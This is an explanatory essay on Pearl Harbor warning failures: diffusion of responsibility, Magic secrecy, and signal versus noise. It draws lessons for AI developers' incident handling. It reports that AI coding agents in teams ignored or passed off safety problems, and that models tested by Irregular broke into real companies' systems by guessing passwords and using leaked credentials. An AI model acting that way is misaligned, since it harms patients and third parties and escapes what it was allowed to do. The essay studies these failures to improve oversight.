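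### How much of their testimony survived

The board heard Bratton and Sadtler almost three years after these events, and its account relied heavily on their memories. Stimson then had Clausen question the main witnesses again. Bratton, Sadtler, Gerow and Smith all gave new affidavits, according to Clausen's report to Stimson, which the Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack also printed.

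Bratton withdrew much of his story about the evening of 6 December and now believed that only the State Department's copy had gone out that night. This removed the main evidence that Smith had held back an urgent message for Marshall. Gerow and Smith did not remember the visits Sadtler described. Clausen worked for Stimson, whose department was accused, so the later testimony he took is not automatically more reliable than the earlier testimony. But Bratton's correction deserves some weight, because his original account had helped his own case.

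The board's report is inconsistent about when the "winds" message arrived, with dates from 3 to 6 December, and Bratton told the board that he had never received a genuine one before the attack. The congressional committee later concluded that no genuine signal of a break with the United States had reached either department in time. Sadtler may well have been right that war was close, but he seems to have acted on a false report.

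The news that Japan was destroying its codes was genuine, and the War Department sent Short no further warning before 7 December. The evidence for Gerow's refusal on 3 December is mainly Bratton's word, but it fits how Gerow handled Short's reply. In both cases he assumed that Hawaii already had what it needed.

### Why people wait for one another

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, tested whether people are slower to act in an emergency when they think others know about it. They put each of 72 students alone in a small room to discuss personal problems with other students over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. One speaker mentioned early on that he was prone to seizures, and later he began to stammer, choke and beg for help. The researchers timed how long the real student took to leave the room and report the seizure.

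The experimenters varied how many other people the student thought were listening. Nobody could tell what the other listeners were doing, because only one microphone worked at a time. The table gives the results for women students.

| Others the student thought were listening | Students | Reported before the seizure ended | Average time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
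| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Everyone who thought she was the only listener eventually reported the seizure, but only 62% of those in the largest group ever did. Many of those who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, so they did not seem indifferent. Darley and Latané thought these people were still undecided, rather than decided against helping. They offered three reasons why a crowd might have this effect: the duty to act is shared, the blame for not acting is shared, and each person can suppose that somebody else is already dealing with it.

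For the victim, a larger group also means more potential helpers. If each listener acts independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* listeners helps is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a single listener, the victim's chance of help by the end of the seizure is 85%. With five listeners at 31% each, it is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%. But after 45 seconds, a single listener had helped about half the time, while the calculated chance of help with five listeners was still zero. The effect is most harmful when the first minutes matter, or when a group has only a few members who could act.

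The third reason, that somebody else must be dealing with it, is close to what happened in Hawaii, though the comparison is loose. Any student could have done the whole job alone by walking down the corridor, whereas Short had no long-range patrols to send and Kimmel did not command the Army's guns. The students also could not check on one another, while Kimmel and Short could have asked each other, which makes their silence harder to excuse.

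Students in the experiment's larger groups said they had been aware of the others but that this had made no difference to what they did, yet response rates fell as group size increased. An employee interviewed for an inquiry may likewise be sincere but mistaken when he says that a crowded alert channel did not affect his judgement.

### Diffusion of responsibility among AI agents

Teams of AI agents can show a similar pattern. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine on the same software tasks, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. In each team, a project manager divided the work into eight modules and gave one to each of eight coding agents, which could not message one another. The researchers ran most combinations of model and team design about thirty times.

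In the first task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000, but no program could do both on the test data. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught. In the second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to attract views while keeping misinformation out of its top fifty articles. These goals could not both be met either. The safety score was the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

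In the remedy that worked best, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system and made one coding agent the safety lead, with authority to change any file. The table gives differences in average safety score, in percentage points.

| Model | Sepsis: team compared with single agent | Sepsis: gain from safety lead | Sepsis: gain from lead and document | Recommender: team compared with single agent | Recommender: gain from lead and document |
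|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 | +79 | +84 | −3 | +4 |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 | +23 | +29 | −17 | +15 |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 | +38 | +36 | −12 | +4 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | +16 | +19 | −14 | +12 |
| Opus 4.1 | −5 | −1 | +11 | −15 | +10 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A developer therefore cannot assume that more capable models will make safer teams, and cannot predict a team's behaviour from tests of a single agent.

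To look for the cause, Srinivasan and colleagues had another Claude model read the agents' transcripts. The model recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was harming patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often than single agents. Agents in teams tended to stay within their own module, and some who saw a problem ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on sepsis. When the researchers controlled for testing, noticing and fixing, the difference fell to 4 points.

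Diffusion of responsibility explains the recommender results much less well. The same three behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap there, a result that was not statistically significant. In the sepsis case, the estimate was 84%, but this does not prove that the behaviours caused the gap, because the researchers randomly assigned team designs and could only observe how agents behaved within them.

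Several plausible remedies did not reliably close the gap. These included having agents review one another's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems, and telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. A group chat was also unreliable, though it helped somewhat on sepsis with the newest models. Requiring agents to escalate any concern to the manager was unreliable too, perhaps because an agent that never runs the whole program has no concern to escalate.

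In a further experiment, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. Opus 4.1 teams again did worse than single agents, but teams with an independent ethics lead did better than single agents. The gap between teams and single agents was smaller for most of the other models. All of this evidence comes from one company's models, and from tasks where greater safety always required giving something up.

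### If AI agents triage incident signals

A developer might well use a team of agents to sort its AI incident signals. One agent could summarise a flagged conversation, a second could check the user's earlier activity, and a third could compare the case with company policy. Each might do its part correctly without any of them checking whether the whole case needed a person's attention. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test the sorting of incident signals, but their sepsis teams failed similarly, because modules could look fine even when the finished program sent sick patients home.

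Their results suggest giving one agent responsibility for each case from the first alert until somebody closes it. That agent should be able to reopen other agents' work and send the case to a named employee. Testing each agent separately would not be enough to catch failures, so the developer should regularly run old cases with known outcomes through the complete system and count how many reach a person.

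A triage system with a more cautious lead would probably also send reviewers more false alarms, and their time is limited. In the sepsis task, catching more cases meant treating more patients, many of whom were healthy. The safety lead alone brought no benefit for Opus 4.1 on sepsis and little for the recommender overall, so a developer should measure the benefit with its own models before relying on it.

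### Could the work have been undivided?

Large organisations need specialists. Gerow's planners could not have decoded and translated Japanese messages, and Bratton's analysts were not responsible for deciding where the Army's aircraft and ammunition should go. There was also a good reason not to let intelligence officers issue orders. Sadtler told the Army Pearl Harbor Board that he and his colleagues had thought Japan might declare war on Sunday 30 November, a forecast he admitted "proved to be a 'dud'". If every such forecast had gone to Hawaii as an order, Short would have had reason to discount the next one.

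The objection is correct but incomplete, because the services could have kept their specialists and still made someone responsible for decisions that involved both services. In Hawaii, neither commander was responsible for deciding whether the Navy's patrols and the Army's alert together amounted to a defence against air attack. The unified command that the inquiries later favoured was one way to assign that decision.

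Washington is a less clear case. Gerow had the authority to propose another warning, he received the same intelligence as the other senior officials, and Short's reply had crossed his desk. His refusal was a bad judgement on a matter that was his to decide. Divided responsibility better explains why nobody challenged the refusal or compared what G-2 expected Japan to do with what Short had reported doing.

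Soon after the attack, the War Plans Division began following up on other offices' work without taking it over. In January 1942 the commander of American forces in Britain complained that Washington was ignoring his requests for staff. A War Plans officer found that the personnel division had issued the instructions, but another office had held them up on the word of someone its officer could no longer remember. Later cables had gone to the Air Forces by mistake. Only 34 men were involved, and the matter was not formally War Plans' responsibility, but *Transition Into War* records that Gerow told his officers to follow it up until the men and the information arrived.

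Old habits lasted longer in the handling of Magic. On 29 December Marshall had Colonel Matthew Ridgway of War Plans check that decoded intelligence was reaching the Caribbean command. Bratton told Ridgway that there was a "flexible arrangement" under which either War Plans or Bratton himself sent it. Ridgway objected to dividing the responsibility this way.

AI developers have similar specialists, such as the separate research and security teams at OpenAI. A research engineer may know that a model is behaving oddly, while a security engineer knows which outside systems it could reach. The teams can stay separate as long as one named person decides what to do when a signal concerns both, and has the authority to stop the model while investigating.

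## Compartmented secrecy

Compartmented secrecy means restricting information to a short list of people, so others who could use it never see it. Washington handled Magic this way, and neither Kimmel nor Short was on the list. Most of the inquiries accepted that the list had to be short but criticized Washington for doing too little for the people it left out.

Admiral King explained the need for secrecy in a November 1944 memorandum, printed in *Congressional Investigation Pearl Harbor Attack*. He wrote that all of Japan's codes had the same general structure, so breaking one made it easy to break the others. If the Japanese learned that the Americans had read their diplomatic messages in 1941, they would probably change the whole system, and the Americans would also lose their knowledge of Japanese ship and troop movements. King thought Japan might have won the Battle of Midway in June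 1942 if the Americans had not been reading its messages.

The stakes were somewhat lower in 1941, when the Americans could not yet read most Japanese naval messages. But a leak would still have deprived them of their best source on Japan's intentions just as war approached.

### Who read Magic

The regular readers of the translations were Roosevelt, Hull, Stimson, Knox, Marshall, Stark and the heads of the two services' intelligence and war plans staffs. Couriers brought them the translations in locked pouches, waited while they read, and took the papers away. Bratton sometimes stood by while Gerow or Miles went through a folder, in case they had questions. He told the Army Pearl Harbor Board that the policy-makers and planners "all had the same picture".

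The readers had all seen the same papers, at least in principle. But they had to hand back each folder, so they could not easily compare a new message with one from six weeks earlier. The system also left no record of who had read what. The Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack found no definite way to establish that any individual had seen a particular message, according to *Intelligence at Pearl Harbor* (1946), a study of the committee's report by the Central Intelligence Group, a forerunner of the CIA. Readers did not initial the messages, so a courier was "at the complete mercy of superior officers" if they denied receiving something. Bratton's changing account of the evening of 6 December mattered so much because no receipt could confirm or refute it. Three years after the attack, the Army's chief lawyer still listed "who got each message, when and in what form"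 among the unexplored leads, in a memorandum that the committee printed.

The Magic distribution list left out some people who plainly needed the information. In February 1941 Tokyo sent its Washington embassy a detailed outline of the espionage information it wanted from the United States. The FBI was responsible for catching spies, but nobody told it about the message. General Hayes Kroner, who ran the intelligence branch of G-2, never had access to Magic, although his subordinate Bratton was on loan to Miles to deliver it. The committee pointed out that many clerks, translators and technicians handled Magic every day, and that senior officials deserved at least as much trust. It concluded that Washington had come to value the secrecy of the codebreaking above the information it produced.

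### What reached Hawaii

The Army sent Short no Magic. It considered its own codes less secure than the Navy's, and Miles thought the Navy would promptly pass such intelligence to Short's headquarters. The Navy also objected to the Army sending any Magic without permission, and a general policy barred G-2 from giving it to intelligence officers overseas.

Kimmel was somewhat better informed, because the Navy occasionally sent him a paraphrase or an estimate based on Magic. Stark and Turner both believed that he was receiving Magic itself, but neither checked in more than six months of worsening relations with Japan. Secrecy made this kind of mistake hard to discover, since a commander cannot ask for a message he does not know about, and few people around him could have told him about it.

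Between 3 and 6 December Kimmel received four reports that the Japanese were destroying codes and confidential papers. He did not pass them to Short, and later testified that he had not considered the news "of any vital importance". Short called it "the one thing that would have affected me more than any other matter". The committee found Kimmel's silence inexcusable. But Short's assistant intelligence officer had heard much the same from Navy sources by about 3 December, and had also heard from the FBI that the Japanese in Honolulu were burning papers. Some evidence, which the committee's two dissenting senators doubted, suggests that Short's staff told him this, in which case the news affected him much less than he later said it would have.

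The warnings also failed to reach some officers serving under the commanders in Hawaii. Kimmel did not make sure that Bellinger, who was responsible for the Navy's patrol planes, knew of the war warning. Another admiral, John Newton, took a task force out of Pearl Harbor without having seen any of the warnings. Neither case had anything to do with protecting Magic. Short had been instructed to tell only the "minimum essential officers", and the committee thought he had interpreted this too narrowly.

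### The request for ships' berths

On 24 September 1941 Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which warships lay in each. It also asked to be told when two or more ships were side by side at the same wharf. American codebreakers translated the message on 9 October. In November Tokyo asked for reports twice a week, at varying intervals, and told the consulate to take extra care to keep the reporting secret.

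Nobody sent either message to Hawaii. Critics later called the September request the "bomb plot" message, because it seemed to divide the harbour into targets. The committee did not think Washington should have drawn that conclusion, but it held that the requests showed a particular interest in the Pacific Fleet's base and that Kimmel and Short should have received them.

Senior officers in Washington had some excuse. Admiral Theodore Wilkinson, the former head of Naval Intelligence, testified that the Japanese were known for collecting every scrap of information, and that they were also investigating naval installations at Seattle, San Diego, Panama and Manila. Japanese officers questioned after the war did not list the berthing plan among the information the attacking force had used. Still, the plan would have mattered more to Kimmel than to anyone in Washington, because he commanded the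 ships. He might have asked why the Japanese wanted to know which ones were moored side by side, and he could have moved them.

Short might also have done nothing. On the evening of 6 December, an assistant intelligence officer brought him the transcript of a telephone call between Honolulu and Japan that the FBI had intercepted. The caller in Japan asked about aircraft flights, searchlights and the ships at Pearl Harbor. The FBI's agent was alarmed, but Short and his intelligence chief thought their assistant was perhaps "too intelligence conscious". Kimmel did not see the transcript until after the attack, because the Navy had set it aside for its Japanese linguists to study. The committee thought the call pointed directly at Hawaii.

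### The fourteen-part message and Marshall's last warning

Secrecy was only one reason the fourteen-part Japanese message did not produce a timely warning. Roosevelt read the first thirteen parts at about 9:30 p.m. on 6 December and remarked that this meant war, according to *Military Intelligence*, a short U.S. Army history. Officers in the Army's codebreaking service agreed but felt sure that American forces were already on full alert. None of them was responsible for checking. The committee blamed subordinates in both departments for not getting the thirteen parts to Marshall and Stark that evening, and Miles accepted responsibility in Marshall's case.

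The last part, in which Japan broke off the negotiations, began to arrive at five the next morning. The Americans deciphered it before the Japanese embassy did. Japan had instructed the embassy to deliver the message at 1 p.m. in Washington, which was 7:30 a.m. in Hawaii, 25 minutes before the first bombs fell. Precise delivery times were unusual, especially on a Sunday, and the committee thought the intelligence and war plans staffs should have recognised that Japan might attack somewhere at that hour.

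When Marshall read the instruction, he wrote a warning by hand and telephoned Stark. Stark hesitated because he thought the commanders were already alert and another message might confuse them. *Marshall questioned on Pearl Harbor final warning delay* (1945), a press report of Marshall's testimony, describes this exchange. In the message, Marshall told the Pacific commanders that Japan was presenting "what amounts to an ultimatum" at 1 p.m. and that they should be on alert. He admitted he did not know the significance of the hour.

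Marshall had a telephone on his desk but thought it too risky to use. If the Japanese were listening, they might realise that he had read their message before their ambassador delivered it, or they might present the call as a hostile act. He instead sent Bratton to the War Department's message centre, which estimated that delivery would take half an hour. The Army's radio could not get through to Hawaii that morning, so Colonel Edward French, who ran the centre, sent the warning by Western Union to San Francisco and then by RCA's commercial radio to Hawaii. French did not tell Marshall that the Army's radio had failed, and Marshall learned of the commercial route only later.

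The message reached Honolulu a few minutes before the attack. A messenger delivered it to the Army's signal office at 11:45, and Short's staff received the decoded text about seven hours after the attack began. The U.S. Army's brief history places delivery during the Japanese approach, but that seems to be when the message reached Honolulu rather than Short's headquarters.

A telephone call at noon would have given Hawaii less than an hour and a half. That was enough to wake gun crews, but not to prepare the Army's fighters, which needed four hours' notice. A call at nine, when Bratton first tried to reach Marshall, would have given the fighters almost four and a half hours. Fear of exposing Magic explains why Marshall did not telephone, but the delays that morning and the night before did more damage and had less to do with secrecy.

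### The Army Board's share-or-direct rule

In its top-secret report, printed by the Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack, the Army Board held that when the War Department could not disclose vital information to its commanders, the department had "to assume the responsibility for specific directions". The board admired the Army's usual policy of leaving such decisions to the commander on the spot, but presented this as an exception.

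The reasoning can be set out in four steps:

1. A field commander can choose suitable defences only if he has the information that bears on the choice.
2. Headquarters has some of this information and cannot disclose it to him.
3. The choice should therefore pass to headquarters, which has the information he lacks.
4. So headquarters must tell him specifically what to do.

This argument is good in many cases. Superiors normally leave decisions to a local commander because he knows more about them than they do, but secrecy can leave him knowing less. Headquarters cannot withhold information from him and still get the benefit of his judgement, as the board thought the War Department had tried to do with Short.

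The third step, however, depends on headquarters knowing enough about the place it is directing. Choosing among Short's alerts was fairly easy, since each had a written definition. Even so, the board would have preferred to order Alert No. 3, which prepared for an invasion, although Alert No. 2 would have manned the anti-aircraft guns with less disruption. Directing Kimmel's air patrols would have been much harder. He had too few planes to search in every direction each day, and only his own staff knew how long the crews and engines would last, so Washington could have ordered a search but would have had to let him decide where.

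Headquarters must also understand the information it holds. Washington knew that war was close and could have ordered a full alert for that reason alone, as it had in June 1940. But it did not see the importance of the berthing requests, so a rule about issuing directions could not have led it to order Kimmel to move his ships. The rule is weakest for such information, which someone in Hawaii might have understood better than anyone in Washington.

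A commander given an unexplained order also cannot tell when the danger has passed or which part of the order matters most, so headquarters has to keep revising it. If Short had gone on full alert on 27 November without knowing why, he would have had ten quiet days to wonder whether he could relax the alert.

The second step was also doubtful in 1941. The board believed that Washington could safely have sent enough information to inform the Hawaiian commanders of the situation. Marshall's last message supports this, since he included the 1 p.m. deadline from an intercept without mentioning the source.

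### The case for sending estimates

The joint committee thought Washington had acted reasonably in not sending field commanders all of the raw Magic, but should have sent them the relevant parts as estimates of what Japan was likely to do. It found that the officers responsible for Magic had failed to produce these estimates "with that high degree of skill and imagination" the material deserved. It added that careful paraphrasing could have protected the source.

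An assessment can help even when the recipient already has the facts. The Navy Department sent Kimmel the news about the codes and assumed he would know what it meant. Nearly every expert who testified said it meant war, but Kimmel did not read it that way. One more sentence giving the department's interpretation would have removed the doubt. The committee recommended that commanders receive both important intelligence and headquarters' assessment of it.

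Commanders need both the estimate and the intelligence behind it, because the writer of an estimate can leave out what they don't understand. An officer in Washington summarising Japanese espionage in November 1941 might well have written that Tokyo was asking about ships in many ports. That was true, but it would have hidden the unusual request about Pearl Harbor. Under the committee's approach, Kimmel would have received that request along with the summary.

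The committee said it was "problematical" what Kimmel and Short would have done with all the intelligence they said Washington had withheld, given how they had treated the information they did have. It did not claim that better intelligence would certainly have saved the fleet.

### Kinds of secrecy at AI developers

Magic was an unusual secret because disclosure could have destroyed the source. Some of AI developers' secrets are similar. If a company published exactly what triggers its monitors, people planning misuse could word their requests to avoid detection. But much of what developers keep confidential would remain just as useful to them if a few more people knew it.

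Unreleased research models are a common example. A developer may tell only a small group about such a model to keep its methods from competitors. The engineers who defend the company's network may therefore not know that a model running on it is skilled at breaking into computers. They only need to know what the model might do to the network, not how it works. If even the risk is too sensitive to share, the research team can follow the Army Board's rule and tell them to disconnect the test machines from the internet that night. But the team would have to know what other work depends on the connection, or the engineers might reasonably refuse.

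AI companies restrict access to conversations partly to protect users' privacy. Users may discuss an illness, a divorce or a crime with a chatbot, and they have good reason to object if any employee can read what they wrote. But these restrictions can mean that one reviewer sees a worrying conversation, another has seen an earlier one from the same account, and neither has enough information to escalate. Privacy also affects the decision whether to call the police, as in OpenAI's handling of the Tumbler Ridge account. Within the company, a reviewer can often pass on a short description of the danger without the user's name or the full conversation.

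Lawyers may further restrict who learns the details after an incident. Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers from disclosure in court, so the company has a reason to run its investigation through the legal department and share the findings with only a few people. In American law, privilege does not cover the underlying facts. A company can therefore withhold its lawyers' analysis and still tell its engineers, or the owner of a computer that its model accessed, what is in the logs.

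Commercial confidentiality limits what organisations tell each other. Developers hire outside firms to test their models under contracts that can restrict what either party discloses, and companies rarely share embarrassing information with competitors. Even when no contract restricts them, two organisations may each hold only part of the evidence, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did before they shared their findings on the July intrusion.

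Redaction can make it harder for outsiders to check a developer's claims. For example, a developer could let an independent evaluator study internal data on how fast its models are improving, but remove the most informative evidence from the published report because it might help competitors.

This arrangement resembles what the joint committee wanted for Magic. An expert group reads the raw material, and a wider audience receives the group's estimate. This is much better than no outside review, but readers have to trust the evaluator's judgement on the central evidence. King saw a related difficulty in 1944, when he advised against releasing a censored version of the Navy Court's record and preferred to publish almost nothing. He warned that a censored version would be "disjointed and full of unexplained gaps", and that people would suspect the Navy of protecting its admirals. An evaluator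 can reduce similar suspicion by stating how much the developer removed, and why.

### The intrusions at Google, Meta and Anthropic

Several developers had to decide in 2026 whom to tell after their models broke into real companies' systems during tests. Irregular, a security company in San Francisco, ran the tests in which Google's and Meta's models did this. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Google's model, Gemini, had to retrieve information from a fictional company's software. In May it entered three real companies' systems, one by guessing passwords and the others with login details it found in a public repository. It stopped when it identified the companies as real. The fictional company had the same name as a real one, and the test environment had an internet connection that Irregular had not intended. Irregular attributed some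 of Anthropic's cases to the same fault.

Irregular says it notified the developers in late July. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, names them as Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The table compares the notification date with the dates of public disclosures by Google, Anthropic and Meta.

| Company | When Irregular says it told the company | When the company told the public |
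|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Late July | 30 July for the first cases; four cases by 9 September |
| Meta | Late July | 5 or 6 August |
| Google | Late July | 18 September |

Anthropic's dates come from its own *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Meta's date is uncertain by a day, because CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* puts the announcement on a Wednesday, while ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts it on the Thursday. In its statement, Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" and promised a report once it had finished investigating, but did not say when it had learned of the intrusion. Google confirmed its three cases after The Wall Street Journal reported them. Its head of security engineering, Heather Adkins, said her team had contacted the affected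 companies, but did not say when.

About two months passed between the intrusions in May and Irregular's notice to the developers, and another seven weeks passed before Google announced them publicly. Only the second delay was clearly Google's choice. Irregular's statement gives the date it told the developers but not the date it discovered the problem, so it is unclear whether the first delay came from secrecy or from nobody noticing.

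Google had judged that the intrusions did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). This judgment had some merit. The owners of the three systems had the most urgent need to know, because they could change passwords and look for damage, and Google did contact them. Irregular had told the other affected developers directly, and it said when Google made its announcement that it had fixed the known problems weeks earlier. Anyone else running similar tests could have learned of the danger from Anthropic's disclosure in July or Meta's in August.

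Google's silence did little harm, partly because the other companies had spoken. If they had all stayed silent too, a developer that used a different testing firm would have had no reason to check its own internet connections. Google also does not seem to have had a secret comparable to Magic. The fault was public by early August, and admitting that it had affected Gemini would not have made the fault harder to detect or repair.

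Irregular was in a more difficult position, because warning one client about an incident could reveal another client's confidential information. The Army Board's rule suits a testing firm in that position. The firm can tell every client to suspend a particular test, close the internet connection and search the logs for contact with outside systems, without naming the company whose model revealed the fault. The instruction would still have to be precise. A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards, and so had different expectations of how the tests would run.

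## Signals, noise and false alarms

Even a commander who saw every intercept would have had to work out which ones mattered. The best-known study of the attack, *Pearl Harbor* by the American defence analyst Roberta Wohlstetter (1962), centres on this difficulty. Wohlstetter argued that the Americans had the relevant signals but could not pick them out from the noise. A signal is evidence that points to the coming event, and noise is the irrelevant or misleading evidence around it.

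The New York Sun's *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94, Defense Analyst* quotes Wohlstetter as writing, "Never before have we had so complete an intelligence picture of the enemy." But much of the intelligence suggested targets other than Pearl Harbor. History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* mentions Siberia, the Panama Canal and the Philippines, and adds that American planners could hardly believe Japan would start a war it had no hope of winning.

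Noise in this sense can be accurate. Japanese troopships were heading south in November 1941, and Japan did attack there. One way to separate signal from noise is to ask how much more likely the evidence would be if the event were coming than if it were not. Consulates are much more likely to burn their codes before a war than at other times, so the burning was a strong signal of war. But it was equally likely whether Japan meant to strike Hawaii or Malaya first, so it did not help predict the first target. These likelihoods are easier to judge once you know the outcome, and some of Wohlstetter's critics dispute how much of the evidence pointed to Pearl Harbor.

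### The Mori call

The intercepted telephone call that Short dismissed on the evening of 6 December is known as the Mori call, after the Honolulu family that took part. Besides the questions about aircraft, searchlights and ships, the speakers talked about flowers. According to the Central Intelligence Group, the Americans presumed that the flowers were a code.

Innocent explanations were easy to find. Anyone on Oahu could see the planes and the searchlights, and flowers are an ordinary topic of conversation. If the flowers were a code, the Navy was sensible to leave the transcript to its linguists, but nobody seems to have treated their study of it as urgent.

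### The submarine and the radar contact

Two more contacts came the next morning, one by the Navy and one by the Army. William Outerbridge, captain of the destroyer Ward, described the first in *Submarine Contacts Outside Pearl Harbor, December 7th, 1941*. George Elliott, one of two privates at the Opana radar station on Oahu's northern tip, described the second in *Testimony of George E. Elliott, Jr*. Both documents are from the Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack. The table combines the two men's accounts with the Roberts Commission's report, which the U.S. Senate (1942) printed.

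| Time | Outside the harbour | Opana radar |
|---|---|---|
| 3:58 | The minesweeper Condor's crew signal to the Ward that they have seen what looks like a submarine | |
| 4:00 | | The day's three hours of operation begin |
| 4:58 | The harbour's anti-torpedo net opens for two minesweepers and stays open until 8:40 | |
| About 5:20 | The Condor's crew explain that the object was heading for the harbour entrance; the Ward has been searching to the west | |
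| About 6:40 | The Ward attacks a submarine | |
| 6:53 | Outerbridge sends a second, clearer report | |
| 7:02 | | The operators see a large flight 136 or 137 miles away |
| About 7:10 | | Elliott telephones the information centre |
| 7:12 | The watch officer ashore has Outerbridge's report | |
| Between 7:12 and 7:20 | | A lieutenant tells the operators to forget the flight |
| 7:55 | The first bombs fall | |

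Outerbridge did not report the 3:58 sighting. He thought the object might have been a buoy. The Condor's captain had not reported it either, and Outerbridge reasoned that "if he didn't report it, he must not think it is a submarine". An early report could have given someone a reason to close the net, though the submarines did no known damage with their torpedoes.

Outerbridge acted much faster on the second sighting. The helmsman at first took this object for a buoy too, but Outerbridge had orders to attack any unescorted submarine in the restricted area, and he had no doubt what to do once he was sure it was one. His first message said only that he had dropped depth charges on a submarine, and he feared people ashore would think he had attacked "a blackfish or a whale". So he sent another, adding that he had fired on it, which meant the target had been visible on the surface. The ship's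 action report, in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Ward, Report of Pearl Harbor Attack*, puts the second message at 6:45, eight minutes earlier than his testimony does.

The report could have been one more mistaken sighting. Earlier reports of submarines had plagued the local patrols, according to the Dictionary of American Naval Fighting Ships, and requests for confirmation slowed the news down. The watch officer told his chief of staff, and the Navy sent a destroyer to investigate. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser describes a round of telephone calls that eventually reached Kimmel and Admiral Claude Bloch, who commanded the naval district. But no officer had a standing order to issue a general alert after a submarine attack at the harbour entrance. Outerbridge himself did not expect an attack on the harbour, and when he heard explosions from it, he supposed that workmen were blasting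 a new road.

At Opana, Elliott wanted to report the planes, but Joseph Lockard, the more experienced operator, thought their work had ended at seven. Elliott took seven or eight minutes to persuade him. Nobody answered the direct line to the information centre, so Elliott tried the ordinary line and reached a switchboard operator, who said nobody was around and he did not know what to do. A few minutes later Lieutenant Kermit Tyler called back. He was expecting American B-17 bombers from the mainland and told Lockard "don't worry about it", according to the National WWII Museum's *Kermit Tyler*.

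Tyler's explanation was reasonable because B-17s were due that morning, but it fitted the size of the flight less well. The operators were looking at the first wave of 183 Japanese planes, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reports was the biggest blip they had ever seen. According to Time, the Army Pearl Harbor Board held that Tyler had assumed the authority to decide and should bear the consequences. That seems harsh, since he was at the centre for training and the Army had left him there without another officer.

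Elliott insisted on tracking the planes until they were 15 to 20 miles away, where echoes from the mountains hid them. He and Lockard then took their log back to camp to show off how far away they had detected a flight. The log recorded that the planes had come from the north, which could have helped a search for the carriers. But Elliott testified that only curious men from his own camp asked him about it that day.

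### Two weak signals together

By 7:20 the Navy had a report of a submarine at the harbour entrance and the Army had a report of a large flight to the north. Each had a plausible innocent explanation. The lookout could have mistaken a whale for a submarine, and the aircraft could have been American bombers arriving. But these explanations were independent, so one being true would not have made the other more likely.

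As an invented example, suppose that the chance of an attack that morning was 1 in 10,000, and that each report was 30 times as likely with an attack under way as without one. Either report alone would raise the chance to about 0.3%. If their errors were independent, the two together would multiply the odds by 900 and raise the chance to about 8%.

Only someone who saw both reports could have made that calculation. The Navy was supposed to post officers to the Army's information centre, where they might have seen both, but the Roberts Commission found that the Navy had not yet chosen them.

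### The forecast of 30 November

False alarms can make people less willing to believe a later warning. Wohlstetter thought the Americans had dropped their guard in this way after earlier signs of an attack came to nothing. Sadtler's "dud", the forecast of war for Sunday 30 November, is a good example. The Army Board's top-secret report, which the Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack printed, lists intelligence of 24 November that Tokyo had fixed the 29th as its date for offensive operations. But the weekend passed quietly, and on Monday the first orders for Japanese consulates to destroy their codes arrived.

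The forecast was right about Japan's intentions and wrong about the date by only a week. Still, an officer who had prepared for war that Sunday would naturally question the next prediction on Friday. There is little evidence that this happened, because the board did not blame the failed forecast for anyone's later inaction. Gerow gave a different reason for refusing the new warning that Sadtler proposed on 5 December, and the failed forecast had not discouraged Sadtler from proposing it. The doubts about submarine sightings are better evidence that false alarms had made people less attentive, since Outerbridge rewrote his message to overcome those doubts.

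### When to act on an uncertain warning

In his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that one cause of surprise is people's inability to rise to an occasion "until they are sure it is the occasion", which he added is usually too late (quoted in SKMurphy, *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018). An organisation's threshold for action is the strength of evidence it requires before taking a given step. People who wait until they are sure have set that threshold near 100%.

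A better threshold depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the harm is coming, *C_false* the cost of acting when it is not, and *C_miss* the cost of failing to act when it is. Acting has the lower expected cost when

*p* × *C_miss* > (1 − *p*) × *C_false*,

which rearranges to

*p* > *C_false* / (*C_false* + *C_miss*).

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to act on any warning with more than a 10% chance of being true. If a miss is 999 times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.1%, even though almost all warnings near that threshold will be false alarms.

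The formula assumes that acting prevents all the harm. If it prevents only half, the threshold roughly doubles. This matters for late warnings. General Henry Burgin, who commanded Hawaii's coast artillery, told the Army Board that getting all his guns into position and firing would take from a few minutes to six hours, according to Time. An alert at 7:20 would therefore have prevented much less harm than one the night before. It would still have been worth giving, because waking the gun crews on a Sunday would have been a minor inconvenience.

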